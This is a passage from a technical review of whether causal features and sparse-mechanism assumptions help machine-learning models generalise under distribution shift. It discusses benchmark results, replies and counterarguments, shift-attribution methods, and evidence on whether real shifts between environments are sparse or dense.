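Models using all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both the training and the test environments, allowing for statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. On seven tasks, the models using only the causal features essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

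The conservative causal sets are a weak test of the theory, because the minimax result requires all of the target's direct causes, and diabetes has more than the four in its set. The arguably causal sets are a better approximation, but they never beat the full set either, which is stronger evidence against the theory.

Accuracy did not generally drop less with the causal features either. On seven tasks, it dropped significantly less with all the features than with the causal ones. It dropped less with the causal features only on hospital mortality, where the models using them predicted the most common outcome. On 15 tasks, the drops with all the features and with the arguably causal ones did not differ significantly.

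Most of these drops were modest. The models lost roughly four to five points on diabetes and one to two on unemployment. Predicting "no diabetes" for everyone also loses 4.7 points in the test environment, because diabetes is more common there (last row of the table). The trained models' losses on this task may therefore have had more to do with how common the disease is than with a change in how the features relate to it.

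If the theory is a good guide to these data, the anti-causal features should be the ones that fail. On their own, they did no better than a constant answer in the training environments on any of the five tasks that had them, and they did extremely badly in the test environment on two. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the test environment on all five tasks. A feature that is useless alone can still help when combined with others, just as the blood test in the hospital example was most useful alongside a patient's exposure to dust.

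IRM, REx and three related methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy usually fell between that of models trained on the causal features and models trained on the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found something like the causes, or may just predict weakly. A theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues gives a reason to expect IRM to do poorly here, because in their linear model it needs more training environments than there are unstable features. The income task has only eight training regions for eight features outside the arguably causal set, and the hospital mortality task has only four insurance types in training for about 6,000.

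### Letting an algorithm choose the causes

Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that infer causes from the data. Two classic ones, PC and FCI, use patterns of conditional independence. PC found direct causes of the target in 4 of 14 tasks and FCI in 1. Both classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but it is a consequence according to the medical research that Nastl and Hardt consulted. A more recent algorithm, which they tried only in a preliminary run, returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

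The results for invariant causal prediction are more informative, because this procedure tests the theory's central assumption that some set of features has a stable relation to the target. It rejected every set of features on four of the six tasks where it could be run (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission). On voting it found no causes. On unemployment it returned two features. One was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is more plausibly an effect of being unemployed than a cause.

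If the features had included all the direct causes, and the target's mechanism had been the same in each environment, at least one set of features should usually have passed. The rejections are therefore evidence against the assumption in these four datasets, though they don't measure how badly it fails. The income sample for this test had about 121,000 people, enough to detect differences too small to affect predictions much. The procedure can also reject a stable mechanism if it models the mechanism's shape wrongly.

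Mistakes in classifying features as causal or non-causal probably don't explain the main result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets on each of 14 tasks. Using all the features remained best on every task except predicting whether students answer questions correctly. On that task, accuracy in new schools rose when they dropped the skill that the question tested. This is hard to count in favour of causal features, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

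Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and that it is now up to proponents of causal methods to produce real datasets where the methods succeed.

Sixteen tasks are too few to rule out occasional strong shifts. If causal features perform better in one new environment out of 20, a random sample of 16 would include no such case 44 per cent of the time. Even at a rate of one in six, the sample would include none about 5 per cent of the time. Such shifts matter little if the goal is average accuracy, but they could matter a great deal to a hospital.

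Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the features might be best. If one environment is a reweighting of another, with some kinds of people more common and others less, the best classifier is the same in both. This holds in general only under covariate shift, when the weights depend on the features alone. It then makes sense to approximate the best classifier as closely as possible by using every useful feature.

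### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the causal features had not been stable. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show each feature's concept shift between the training and test environments. They picked the tasks on income, public health coverage and voting because the causal features had performed especially badly on them.

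In the income data, place of birth and race both had large concept shifts, although Nastl and Hardt had labelled them causal. The same was true of age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty in the health coverage data. Many features outside the causal sets had little or no concept shift, so a model that used every feature had reliable predictors that the causal model lacked. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or unobserved confounders had distorted the relations.

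A change in the distribution of one cause can also alter the target's relation to another cause while the mechanism stays the same, as in the earlier example with social status. If New England has more graduates than other regions, people of a given age would earn more there on average, so age would show a concept shift even though it is a genuine cause.

The health coverage task has a more basic problem because it trains on people without a disability and tests on people with one. The survey counts serious difficulty with seeing or remembering as a disability, so presumably almost nobody in the training data has either difficulty. No learner could discover the effect of a feature that never varies, whether or not the feature is a cause.

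The plots are also hard to interpret because they use a distance between datasets that has no natural scale. For the hypertension task, the concept shift for all the features together is 0.04, while the axis for individual features runs to 60,000. It seems risky to conclude much from the height of a single bar.

Machlanski and colleagues then ran a small simulation to show when causal features should win. They generated data from

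$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ is a list of features that they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, $s = 1$. They fitted one linear model to $x$ alone and another to all the features. With $s = 1$ in testing as well, the model with all the features was more accurate. With $s = -1$, the relation between $\mathbf{r}$ and the target reverses, and the model that used only $x$ was more accurate.

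If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the model with all the features has an expected squared error of $1 + (s-1)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$, and the model with only $x$ has $1 + s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$. When $\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert = 1$, the errors are 1 and 2 without a shift, and 5 and 2 after the reversal. The two errors are equal at $s = \tfrac12$ for any $\mathbf{b}$, so the extra features increase the error once their relation to the target has lost more than half its strength.

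However, the simulation is less about causes than it appears. Its equation produces $y$ from both $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$. If we read the equation as a causal assignment, $\mathbf{r}$ contains causes of the target, and changing $s$ changes the target's mechanism. The simulation therefore shows only that a stable feature is better than an unstable one after a large shift. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, which had genuine causes, effects and confounders, the causal features did better only if the strong shift was confined to the target's effects.

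Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check features for stability before including them. A zero-shot learner, however, has no data from the test environment to check them against. It could compare the training environments with each other, as invariant causal prediction does, but that method usually found no stable features to include.

Nastl and Hardt's practical finding therefore holds. On these datasets, keeping only the features that experts considered causal would have made predictions worse. Machlanski and colleagues are right that this doesn't show that a stable causal mechanism generalises badly, since it is doubtful that any of the feature sets captured one. But this is only a weak defence of Goyal and Bengio's proposal. The variables were already of the kind that people name, and experts had sorted them, yet the expected benefit did not appear. Semantic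 variables are evidently not enough if important causes are missing from the data.

### Do the benchmarks test the idea?

A more general objection is that most benchmarks could not have shown a benefit. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, note that ERM often has the best accuracy in new environments, although it can use any correlation in the training data. They argue that this happens because the correlations in popular benchmarks don't change in a way that hurts accuracy. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test environment or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

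A standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by whether the animal stands on grass or sand. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer in 90 per cent of photographs, and the background does in 95 per cent of training photographs. If the two clues err independently and both animals are equally common, ordinary training will produce a classifier that follows the background whenever the clues disagree. If the background is right in only 92 per cent of test photographs, the correlation has weakened, but this classifier still beats one that uses shape alone. The shape-only classifier can score higher on a benchmark only if the background is right in less than 90 per cent of the test photographs.

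Salaudeen and colleagues propose identifying unsuitable benchmarks by training many models and plotting each model's accuracy in the new environment against its accuracy in the old one. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If relying on unstable correlations lowered accuracy in the new environment, the models that relied on them most would do well in the old environment and badly in the new one, which should break the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a strong positive correlation should not appear under their conditions for a valid test, but they find one in most state-of-the-art benchmarks.

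This seems right about what the benchmarks can measure, but the failed ones are still worth keeping. If researchers keep only the datasets on which ERM does badly, that selection will almost guarantee that other methods look good. Those datasets would show what happens when a shift is harmful. The rest are evidence about how often harmful shifts occur, provided that their designers didn't choose unusually mild shifts.

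A second paper suggests that harmful shifts are more common than the averages imply. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, point out that a test set can mix examples on which a correlation still holds with examples on which it misleads. Suppose that it holds for 60 per cent of test images:

| | Correlation holds (60%) | Correlation misleads (40%) | All test images |
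|---|---|---|---|
| Model better in training | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Model worse in training | 80% | 60% | 72% |

The first model is more accurate overall, and the benchmark appears to have accuracy on the line, but the ranking is reversed on two images in five. The paper's method, OODSelect, uses gradients to search real test sets for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets in which higher accuracy in training predicted lower accuracy in testing, and some contained more than half of the test set.

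Such a search might always find something, because with thousands of images and many models, some images will favour the weaker models by chance, and others will be mislabelled or just difficult. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT IMES, a medical engineering institute, says the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong. They also report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which would be unlikely by chance alone. The subsets' size and coherence make it fairly convincing that better models do worse on them. The remaining question for this report is whether a causal method would do better on the same subsets.

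Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases that might make fairer tests. In the first, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. Sending them home on the basis of a model's prediction would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

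In the second, Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, the recorded measurements changed and models trained on the raw data became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped the measurements into clinical concepts, so that different ways of recording the same quantity counted as one variable. This is a single case, and it relied on experts to do the grouping. Still, it looks like what Goyal and Bengio had in mind, because the new software changed many raw columns but apparently few of the quantities that doctors reason about.

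### More data instead of a better assumption

Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", and accept that they may matter less when datasets are very large. It has since become normal to start from a model pretrained on a very large and varied dataset, so a causal assumption may help less even before the user collects any data.

Pretraining can also introduce a causal assumption through the training data alone. *TabPFN* (2022) describes a network for small tables that learns from artificial datasets, each drawn from a randomly generated structural causal model. Given a new table with some labelled rows, the network predicts the remaining labels directly, without working out which columns cause which.

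Later work suggests that the variety of pretraining tasks matters more than the volume of data. A single table can supply many prediction tasks, because any column can be the target and any selection of the others can be the inputs. A table with 20 columns allows more than ten million tasks. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) kept the rows and columns of each pretraining table fixed and varied only the number of tasks. Models trained on 5 tasks were barely better than chance on new datasets, but those trained on tens of thousands were good, whichever table in the experiment they were pretrained on.

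The number of rows seems to matter much less. *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table* (2025) reports how well a model pretrained on just one table predicts numerical targets in other datasets. Pretraining on a table of 7,063 colleges gave an average $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.694, compared with 0.679 for a forestry table with 581,012 rows and 0.644 for a table of 1,599 plant measurements. The models are given labelled rows from each new table before they predict, so these results concern few-shot performance. They don't show that a pretrained model would still predict well if a mechanism changed between the labelled rows and the rest.

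With images, it is hard to know what counts as new to a pretrained model. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that pretraining on web-scale data has dramatically improved benchmark results, but that it is unclear whether the methods built on top of it have also improved. The paper finds that similarity between the test images and the pretraining data has only a limited effect on performance.

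*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) is more critical of the benchmarks. It examines CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and finds that the supposedly different environments within a standard benchmark cluster closely together. CLIP already scores highly on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its pretraining data included the test images or similar ones. If a model has already learned from many sketches, testing it on sketches doesn't measure generalisation to a new distribution. The paper therefore uses a wider range of datasets, with larger visual shifts and new classes, and finds that they are much harder than the usual tests.

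In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. In the cows and camels example, such a guarantee would depend on whether broad pretraining makes shape a more accurate clue than the background, which is right 95 per cent of the time. If pretraining raises the accuracy of judgements from shape from 90 to 99 per cent, a classifier trained in the ordinary way will follow shape whenever the two clues disagree. If pretraining raises it only to 94 per cent, the classifier will still follow the background and will fail as badly as before when the cows are on sand.

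## Whether real distribution shifts are sparse

The benchmark results don't show why causal features did so badly. Real shifts may change many mechanisms at once, or they may change only a few while the datasets omit the variables that would show this. Researchers have to measure the shifts directly to find out.

### What a count of changed mechanisms would need

A direct test would count the mechanisms that differ between two environments, the set $\Delta(e, e')$. The researcher would have to choose the variables in advance, know the causal graph, and test whether each variable has the same distribution given its direct causes in both environments. This would test whether shifts are sparse (premise 2), but it would give little evidence about whether they come from interventions (premise 1), because one can describe any changed mechanism as an unrecorded intervention.

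Even with the right graph, the number of mechanisms found to have shifted would depend on the sample size. Suppose that, among people with the same values of an outcome's direct causes, the outcome's rate is 30 per cent in one state and 30.5 per cent in another. A standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference about 6 per cent of the time with 1,000 people per state, 68 per cent of the time with 100,000, and almost always with a million. A real mechanism is seldom exactly the same in two places, so with enough data nearly every shift would look dense. It is more useful to ask whether a few mechanisms account for most of the shift.

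### Dividing a change among mechanisms

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, developed a method that comes close to this. It takes a change in the distribution of one variable and divides it among the causal mechanisms. If $T$ is the set of mechanisms that have switched to their new versions, the joint distribution is

$$P_T(X_1, \dots, X_d) = \prod_{j \in T} \tilde{P}(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j) \prod_{j \notin T} P(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j).$$

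The method switches the mechanisms one at a time and records how much the variable of interest changes at each step. The effect of a switch depends on which others came before it, so the method averages over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's joint payoff among its members.

In the rain and umbrella example, suppose that the wet season and the strong winds arrive together. The share of people with open umbrellas rises from 26 to 34 per cent, and the method divides these 8 points as follows:

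| Order of switching | Due to the weather | Due to umbrella habits |
|---|---|---|
| Weather first | +32 | −24 |
| Habits first | +16 | −8 |
| Average | +24 | −16 |

The small overall change conceals two larger ones in opposite directions.

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) notes that the method needs a correct causal graph. Suppose that only the weather changes, but the researcher has drawn the arrow from umbrellas to rain. The method then finds two changed mechanisms instead of one, attributing 23 points of the 40-point rise in rain to people opening umbrellas more often and the other 17 to a change in how rain responds to umbrellas.

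*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same idea to a model's loss of performance. Its method gives an attribution of zero both to mechanisms that stay the same and to mechanisms that change without affecting that model's performance. A shift can therefore be dense even when only a few mechanisms get nonzero attributions.

### Looking for a few responsible features

Other methods avoid the causal graph by looking for features instead of mechanisms. A *sparse joint shift* is one in which, for some small set of features $S$, the distribution of all the other features given $S$ and the target stays the same:

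$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S, Y) = Q(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S, Y),$$

where $P$ is the old distribution, $Q$ is the new one and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$. Label shift is the special case where $S$ is empty.

If the table contains every relevant variable, a change to one mechanism produces a shift of this kind. The ratio of the new joint distribution to the old one depends only on the variable whose mechanism changed and its direct causes, so $S$ can consist of these variables. If that variable has three direct causes, $S$ needs at most four features. The converse doesn't hold, since one or several mechanisms may have changed when $S$ has two features.

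Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, search for the smallest such set using labelled data from the old environment and unlabelled data from the new one. For each candidate set, their method reweights the old examples until the chosen features have the same histograms as in the new data, then estimates the remaining difference between the two distributions. Among the sets that come within 5 per cent of the best match, it picks the smallest. They explain that the problem has no unique answer without an assumption such as sparsity, because infinitely many transformations would turn the old data into the new. Because the method already favours small sets, its results can't provide much evidence that real shifts are sparse.

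Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, treat sparsity as a hypothesis to test. Their framework, SHIFT, first tests whether covariate shift or concept shift has caused an unacceptable loss of accuracy in any sizeable subgroup. If so, it tests whether a change involving only a few variables would explain the loss across all subgroups.

Singh and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts public health insurance from 34 features. The model was trained on 3,166 people in Nebraska. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 per cent in Louisiana, and by 19.4 per cent in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. They grouped the features into five categories and found that a change in the demographic category alone could explain the losses. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic variables, raised its AUC, a measure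 of how well it ranks cases, from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining on everything raised it to 73.0, although the confidence intervals overlap.

SHIFT flags a sparse explanation when a statistical test fails to reject it. The insurance result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because tests on small datasets reject few explanations. Counting a category of several columns as "a few variables" is also a loose use of the term.

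Their other example is more convincing. A model that predicted hospital readmission lost 6.1 per cent of its accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. The most suspicious of the 27 features was the number of emergency department visits, and Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. Once they had corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss from the change in inputs. This one difference in extraction accounted for much of the lost accuracy, even though the hospitals differed in many other ways.

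Such faults can be hard to recognise. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, consider a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Suppose that a fifth of users are inactive and 40 per cent of them cancel, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Then a step that joins two database tables fails for half of all users and records their activity as zero. The cancellation rate among users with zero recorded activity falls from 40 to 17 per cent, because most of these users are in fact active. The fall looks like concept shift, although users' behaviour has not changed.

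Leest and colleagues simulated such a failure, and a real decline in user activity, to test how well one can estimate a model's performance without new labels. A standard method that assumes covariate shift estimated the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.01 when users became less active and 0.16 when the join failed. Assuming that performance had not changed gave a smaller error after the failed join, 0.09. Correcting for a local shift therefore requires knowing where it started as well as knowing that it is local.

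### Many small random changes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, propose a rival model in which every part of the distribution changes. Their example is research teams replicating a study with the same protocol. Each team makes many small errors, which together affect the whole distribution.

The model starts from the target distribution $P^0$ and divides it into $m$ pieces of equal probability. For each environment $k$, it draws a random positive weight $W_j^k$ for each piece $j$, then multiplies the piece's probability by the ratio of that weight to the average weight. With four pieces and weights of 0.8, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.8, the probabilities change from 25 per cent each to 20, 32.5, 27.5 and 20 per cent. Weights for different pieces are independent, but two environments may have correlated weights for the same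 piece, so California and Washington, for example, may depart from the target distribution in similar ways.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler then prove a "distributional" central limit theorem. Let $\phi$ be any quantity with a finite variance, such as income or the product of two measurements. If $m$ is large and the sample from each of the $K$ environments is much larger still, then

$$\sqrt{m}\,\Big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}^k[\phi] - \mathbb{E}^0[\phi]\Big)_{k=1}^{K} \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \mathrm{Var}_0(\phi)\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma_{kl} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W^k, W^l)}{\mathbb{E}[W^k]\,\mathbb{E}[W^l]}.$$

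A shift moves the average of every quantity by a random, roughly normal amount. The typical size of this movement is proportional to how much the quantity varies between individuals, with the same constant of proportionality for all quantities. If $m = 400$ and $\Sigma_{kk} = 1$, the average of any quantity typically moves by a twentieth of that quantity's standard deviation, which is the sampling error from 400 people. Collecting data on a million people from the same environment doesn't reduce this error, but collecting data from more environments can.

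This is very different from what the sparse-change assumption predicts. If one mechanism changes, the averages of some quantities may move a long way, but the averages of quantities it doesn't affect stay the same.

The model also explains why a search for invariant features might fail. For any set of inputs $A$, the average of $Y$ among examples with inputs in $A$ moves by a random amount with a variance of about

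$$\frac{\Sigma_{kk}}{m} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_0(Y \mid X \in A)}{P^0(X \in A)}.$$

This is zero only if $Y$ doesn't vary within $A$. A representation of the inputs sorts them into sets like $A$, so the target's relation to the representation will shift unless the representation determines the target completely. This is true even if the representation consists of the target's direct causes. A method like IRM then has no invariant relation to find.

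But if $m$ is large, each of these changes is small, and a rule that was good in training stays nearly as good. Jeong and Rothenhäusler therefore keep ERM and adjust only the weight of each training environment. If environment $k$ has weight $\beta_k$, the expected extra error in the new environment is proportional to $\beta^\top \Sigma \beta / m$. If two environments have uncorrelated shifts with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give $\beta^\top \Sigma \beta = 0.8$. Using the first environment alone gives 1, and weighting the two equally gives 1.25. So data from a rather different environment can help if its weight is small enough.

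They tested this on US census data by predicting the logarithm of a person's income. The training data came from California at first, and they gradually added data from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different. They chose the weights that best matched the target state's shares of people in about 500 occupations. If nurses made up 3 per cent of workers in California, 1 per cent in Puerto Rico and 2.8 per cent in the target state, the weight on California would be 0.9 based on that occupation alone.

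With Texas as the target, a little Puerto Rican data reduced the error of every method. With more of it, the error rose again for ordinary training and for a method that assumed covariate shift, but stayed low for the new weighting method. With Washington as the target, even a little Puerto Rican data raised the error of the other two methods, and the new method gave that data a weight close to zero. The other target states resembled one of these two cases. The new method needs unlabelled data from the target state, so this isn't strictly a zero-shot test.

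Jeong and Rothenhäusler's evidence that real shifts look like this comes from gene activity in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They picked 1,000 pairs of genes at random and calculated how strongly the two genes' activity varied together in each tissue. They then plotted the 1,000 values for one tissue against those for another. The model predicts an elongated cloud of points if the two tissues have correlated shifts and a shapeless one if they don't. They found both patterns, with a straight line explaining most of the variation for one pair of tissues ($R^2 = 0.708$) and almost none for another ($R^2 = 0.017$). The differences between the brain cortex and other tissues also followed a roughly normal distribution, as the theorem predicts.

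This shows that differences between tissues affect many gene pairs, but it doesn't show that many mechanisms differ. A change in one gene that regulates hundreds of others could produce all of these differences. The plots don't distinguish these cases, because they don't compare each gene's activity across tissues given its direct causes. Related tissues may also resemble each other for ordinary biological reasons. The evidence therefore supports the random model as a description of the recorded data, but it doesn't settle whether few or many causal mechanisms differ.

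### Hidden variables can make a sparse change look dense

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that real shifts often start at a hidden confounder. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a household receives food stamps. A state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets food stamps, but they aren't in the model's data.

Suppose that $U = 1$ for a household in a depressed local economy, which makes it more likely both to have a low income ($X = 1$) and to receive food stamps ($Y = 1$) at any given income. The chance of a low income is 20 per cent in a healthy economy and 60 per cent in a depressed one. The chance of receiving food stamps is 2 or 10 per cent for other households and 30 or 60 per cent for those with a low income, with the higher figure applying in a depressed economy. The only change is that the share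 of households in depressed areas rises from 10 to 50 per cent:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed area, $P(U=1)$ | 10% | 50% |
| Low income, $P(X=1)$ | 24% | 40% |
| Food stamps, $P(Y=1)$ | 11% | 24% |
| Food stamps given a low income, $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Food stamps given a higher income, $P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$ | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Low income given food stamps, $P(X=1 \mid Y=1)$ | 83% | 88% |

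One of the three mechanisms in the full system has changed. But a researcher who records only $X$ and $Y$ sees covariate shift, label shift and concept shift together, and every factor changes in both $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$.

A feature that stands in for the confounder can reduce the concept shift. Suppose the table also has a column that matches $U$ for 90 per cent of households and is otherwise unrelated to income and food stamps. Among low-income households, the chance of receiving food stamps then changes from 31 to 37.5 per cent if the column is 0, and from 52.5 to 59 per cent if it is 1, so the concept shift falls from 15 points to about 6. The column isn't a cause of food stamps, so a model restricted to causal features would discard it. This may partly explain why Nastl and Hardt got the best results from using every feature.

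Reddy and colleagues also ran a simulation in which $Y$ rises with $X$ within every environment, but a hidden confounder has a different average in each. A regression on $X$ alone learned that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises, and IRM and REx made similar mistakes. Giving the regression a summary of each environment, such as the mean and spread of $X$, corrected the direction, and adding a stand-in for the confounder improved the predictions further.

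From this they conclude more generally that a model should learn the relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one. Their proof is not sound in general, because it combines two inequalities that can both be true only if both are equalities. In the food stamp example, one of them is false when the two environments are equally common. A household's income provides 0.021 bits of information about its environment, but only 0.007 bits once we know whether the household receives food stamps. The proof requires the second number to be at least as large as the first. The advice may still be good, but the simulations support it more than the theorem does.

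Their measurements on eight real tables have a similar problem. They found that covariate, label and concept shift were all significantly different from zero in every table, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. For seven of the tables, the estimated concept shift is between 1.88 and 2.13. These values are impossible because the targets are yes-or-no outcomes, which contain at most one bit of information. The estimates are also inconsistent. The concept shift minus the label shift should equal the shift in $P(X \mid Y)$ minus the covariate shift, but for hospital readmission the two differences are 1.96 and 0.01. Even correct non-zero values wouldn't prove hidden confounding, since separate changes to several recorded mechanisms would look the same.

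They report that XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy in new environments with causal features, 76.7 per cent with arguably causal ones and 77.0 per cent with all of them. An ordinary neural network averaged 73.8 per cent with the arguably causal features and 73.3 per cent with the full set. So most of the benefit came from adding the arguably causal features, and the remaining ones helped less consistently.

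### Changes in who gets recorded

A change in selection, or which cases enter the data, can also look dense. Suppose that half of all workers are exposed to dust, and that 40 per cent of exposed workers and 10 per cent of the others have a severe lung disease. In a clinic that sees every worker, 50 per cent of patients have been exposed. If the clinic starts admitting only severe cases, that share rises to 80 per cent, although nobody's exposure has changed.

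This fits poorly with the premise that shifts come from interventions. An ordinary intervention affects only the variable it targets and the variables downstream of it. A change in the clinic's admissions policy, however, alters the recorded distribution of everything upstream of admission, including the causes of the disease. We can still call the change an intervention on the policy, but a method that searches for an intervention on a recorded variable will misidentify it.

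*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* bases a test on this difference. Under fairly general conditions, a change in a single hidden confounder alters the observed mechanisms of exactly the variables it directly affects. A change in a single selection rule alters the observed mechanisms of all the variables upstream of it. In either case, the same group of mechanisms should repeatedly change together. If two mechanisms change independently and each differs in 30 per cent of pairs of environments, both should differ in only 9 per cent of pairs. If both differ in nearly 30 per cent, they probably share a hidden cause.

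The paper's method, STRUBI, takes a causal graph of the recorded variables and looks for such groups. One test used data on eleven proteins and lipids in human immune cells, collected under various molecular interventions. When the researchers removed one protein, PKC, from the data, STRUBI correctly reported a hidden confounder. It identified three of the four proteins that PKC affects directly and two that PKC affects indirectly. When the researchers kept only the cells with high PKC levels before removing PKC from the data, STRUBI correctly reported selection and identified six of the eight variables upstream of PKC.

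A dense pattern in the recorded variables can therefore sometimes be traced to a sparse source. However, STRUBI assumes that changes in the full system are sparse and independent, so its success on these cells doesn't show that the assumption holds elsewhere. The method also needs data from many environments, and a learner often has only a few.

### How common concept shift is between US states

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, provide the largest survey of natural shifts in tabular data. They used US census data to predict whether someone earns over \$50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. For each of these three tasks, they trained models on data from one of 51 states or equivalent areas and tested them on data from another, which gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. This extends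 WhyShift, a benchmark in which Liu and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs and found that concept shift was common.

For each pair, Zeng and colleagues split the loss of performance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. They found mainly concept shift, which they attribute to missing variables. In images, by contrast, they expect most shifts to be in the inputs, because people label the same picture similarly everywhere.

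Concept shifts undermine zero-shot prediction from the recorded causes, which requires the target's relation to those causes to stay the same. They are less informative about sparsity, because a concept shift could come from one hidden variable or from hundreds of separate differences between two states.

Zeng and colleagues considered it impossible to generalise to a completely unknown environment, and looked for models that adapt quickly instead. They wrote each row of the table as text ("The [feature name] is [value]"), used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of the missing variables.

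They compared this with methods that use the table's original columns, such as XGBoost, and counted how often each came first, ignoring pairs where the best two methods were within one percentage point of each other. The embeddings came first in 85 per cent of the remaining pairs on income, 78 per cent on moving house and 45 per cent on health insurance. After the network had trained on 32 labelled people from the new state, these figures were 86, 86 and 56 per cent. They chose every method's settings using another 32 labelled people from the new state, so even the first results aren't strictly zero-shot.

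Adaptation helped most where concept shift was strongest. On health insurance, it raised the F1 score by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. Updating the whole network gave similar results to methods that change only a small number of parameters, except that one of these methods did worse on health insurance. This is some evidence against the idea that fast relearning depends on confining updates to a small part of the model, although the parameters these methods change don't correspond to causal mechanisms.

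They also tried adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia, which could stand in for a hidden confounder. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others. That isn't surprising, because each network trained on a single state. The description was the same for every training example, so the network couldn't learn how differences between economies affect the target.

### Where sparse shifts are plausible

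Given the argument from locality, sparse shifts are most plausible when someone deliberately changes one thing and compares the system shortly before and after. Laboratory experiments on cells are like this, because biological interventions usually target one feature at a time (*Identifying Structural Biases*). Moving a single object with a robot is similar. Methods that use sparse changes to recover a causal graph are also most likely to work in these settings. Because a simulator's designer can guarantee that only one mechanism changes, experiments in simulators can show whether a learner benefits from sparse changes, but not how common such changes are outside simulators.

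Changes to software and recording practices are probably the best examples of sparse shifts outside the laboratory. The problem with the readmission model was one inconsistently extracted feature, and a failed join is a single event with a single fix. These shifts are sparse only if the model of the system includes how the data were recorded, which models of patients or customers normally leave out.

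Differences between states, countries or decades are much less likely to be sparse. A single hidden variable could explain a shift that looks dense, but it is hard to believe that one variable explains the differences between California and Puerto Rico. Even if it did, a learner that couldn't observe that variable would still face a dense shift, and would need either good proxies for it or some labelled examples from the new place.

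Many shifts probably combine sparse and dense changes, as when a hospital replaces its records system while its patients, staff and treatments slowly change. Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggest combining sparse and dense models for such cases but leave this to future work. A method built this way would search for a few large changes and assume that every other mechanism had changed slightly. It would also need a threshold for how large a change must be to justify using data to relearn the mechanism.

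## Learning the variables from sparse changes

Camera images don't come with a list of causal variables, so a learner of the kind Goyal and Bengio propose has to find the variables itself. The sparse-change assumption might help with this too, because if it holds, a description of the data in which every change looks dense is probably wrong. The idea is easiest to analyse when the learner already has the variables and only has to learn which ones cause which.

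### Counting changes under each candidate graph

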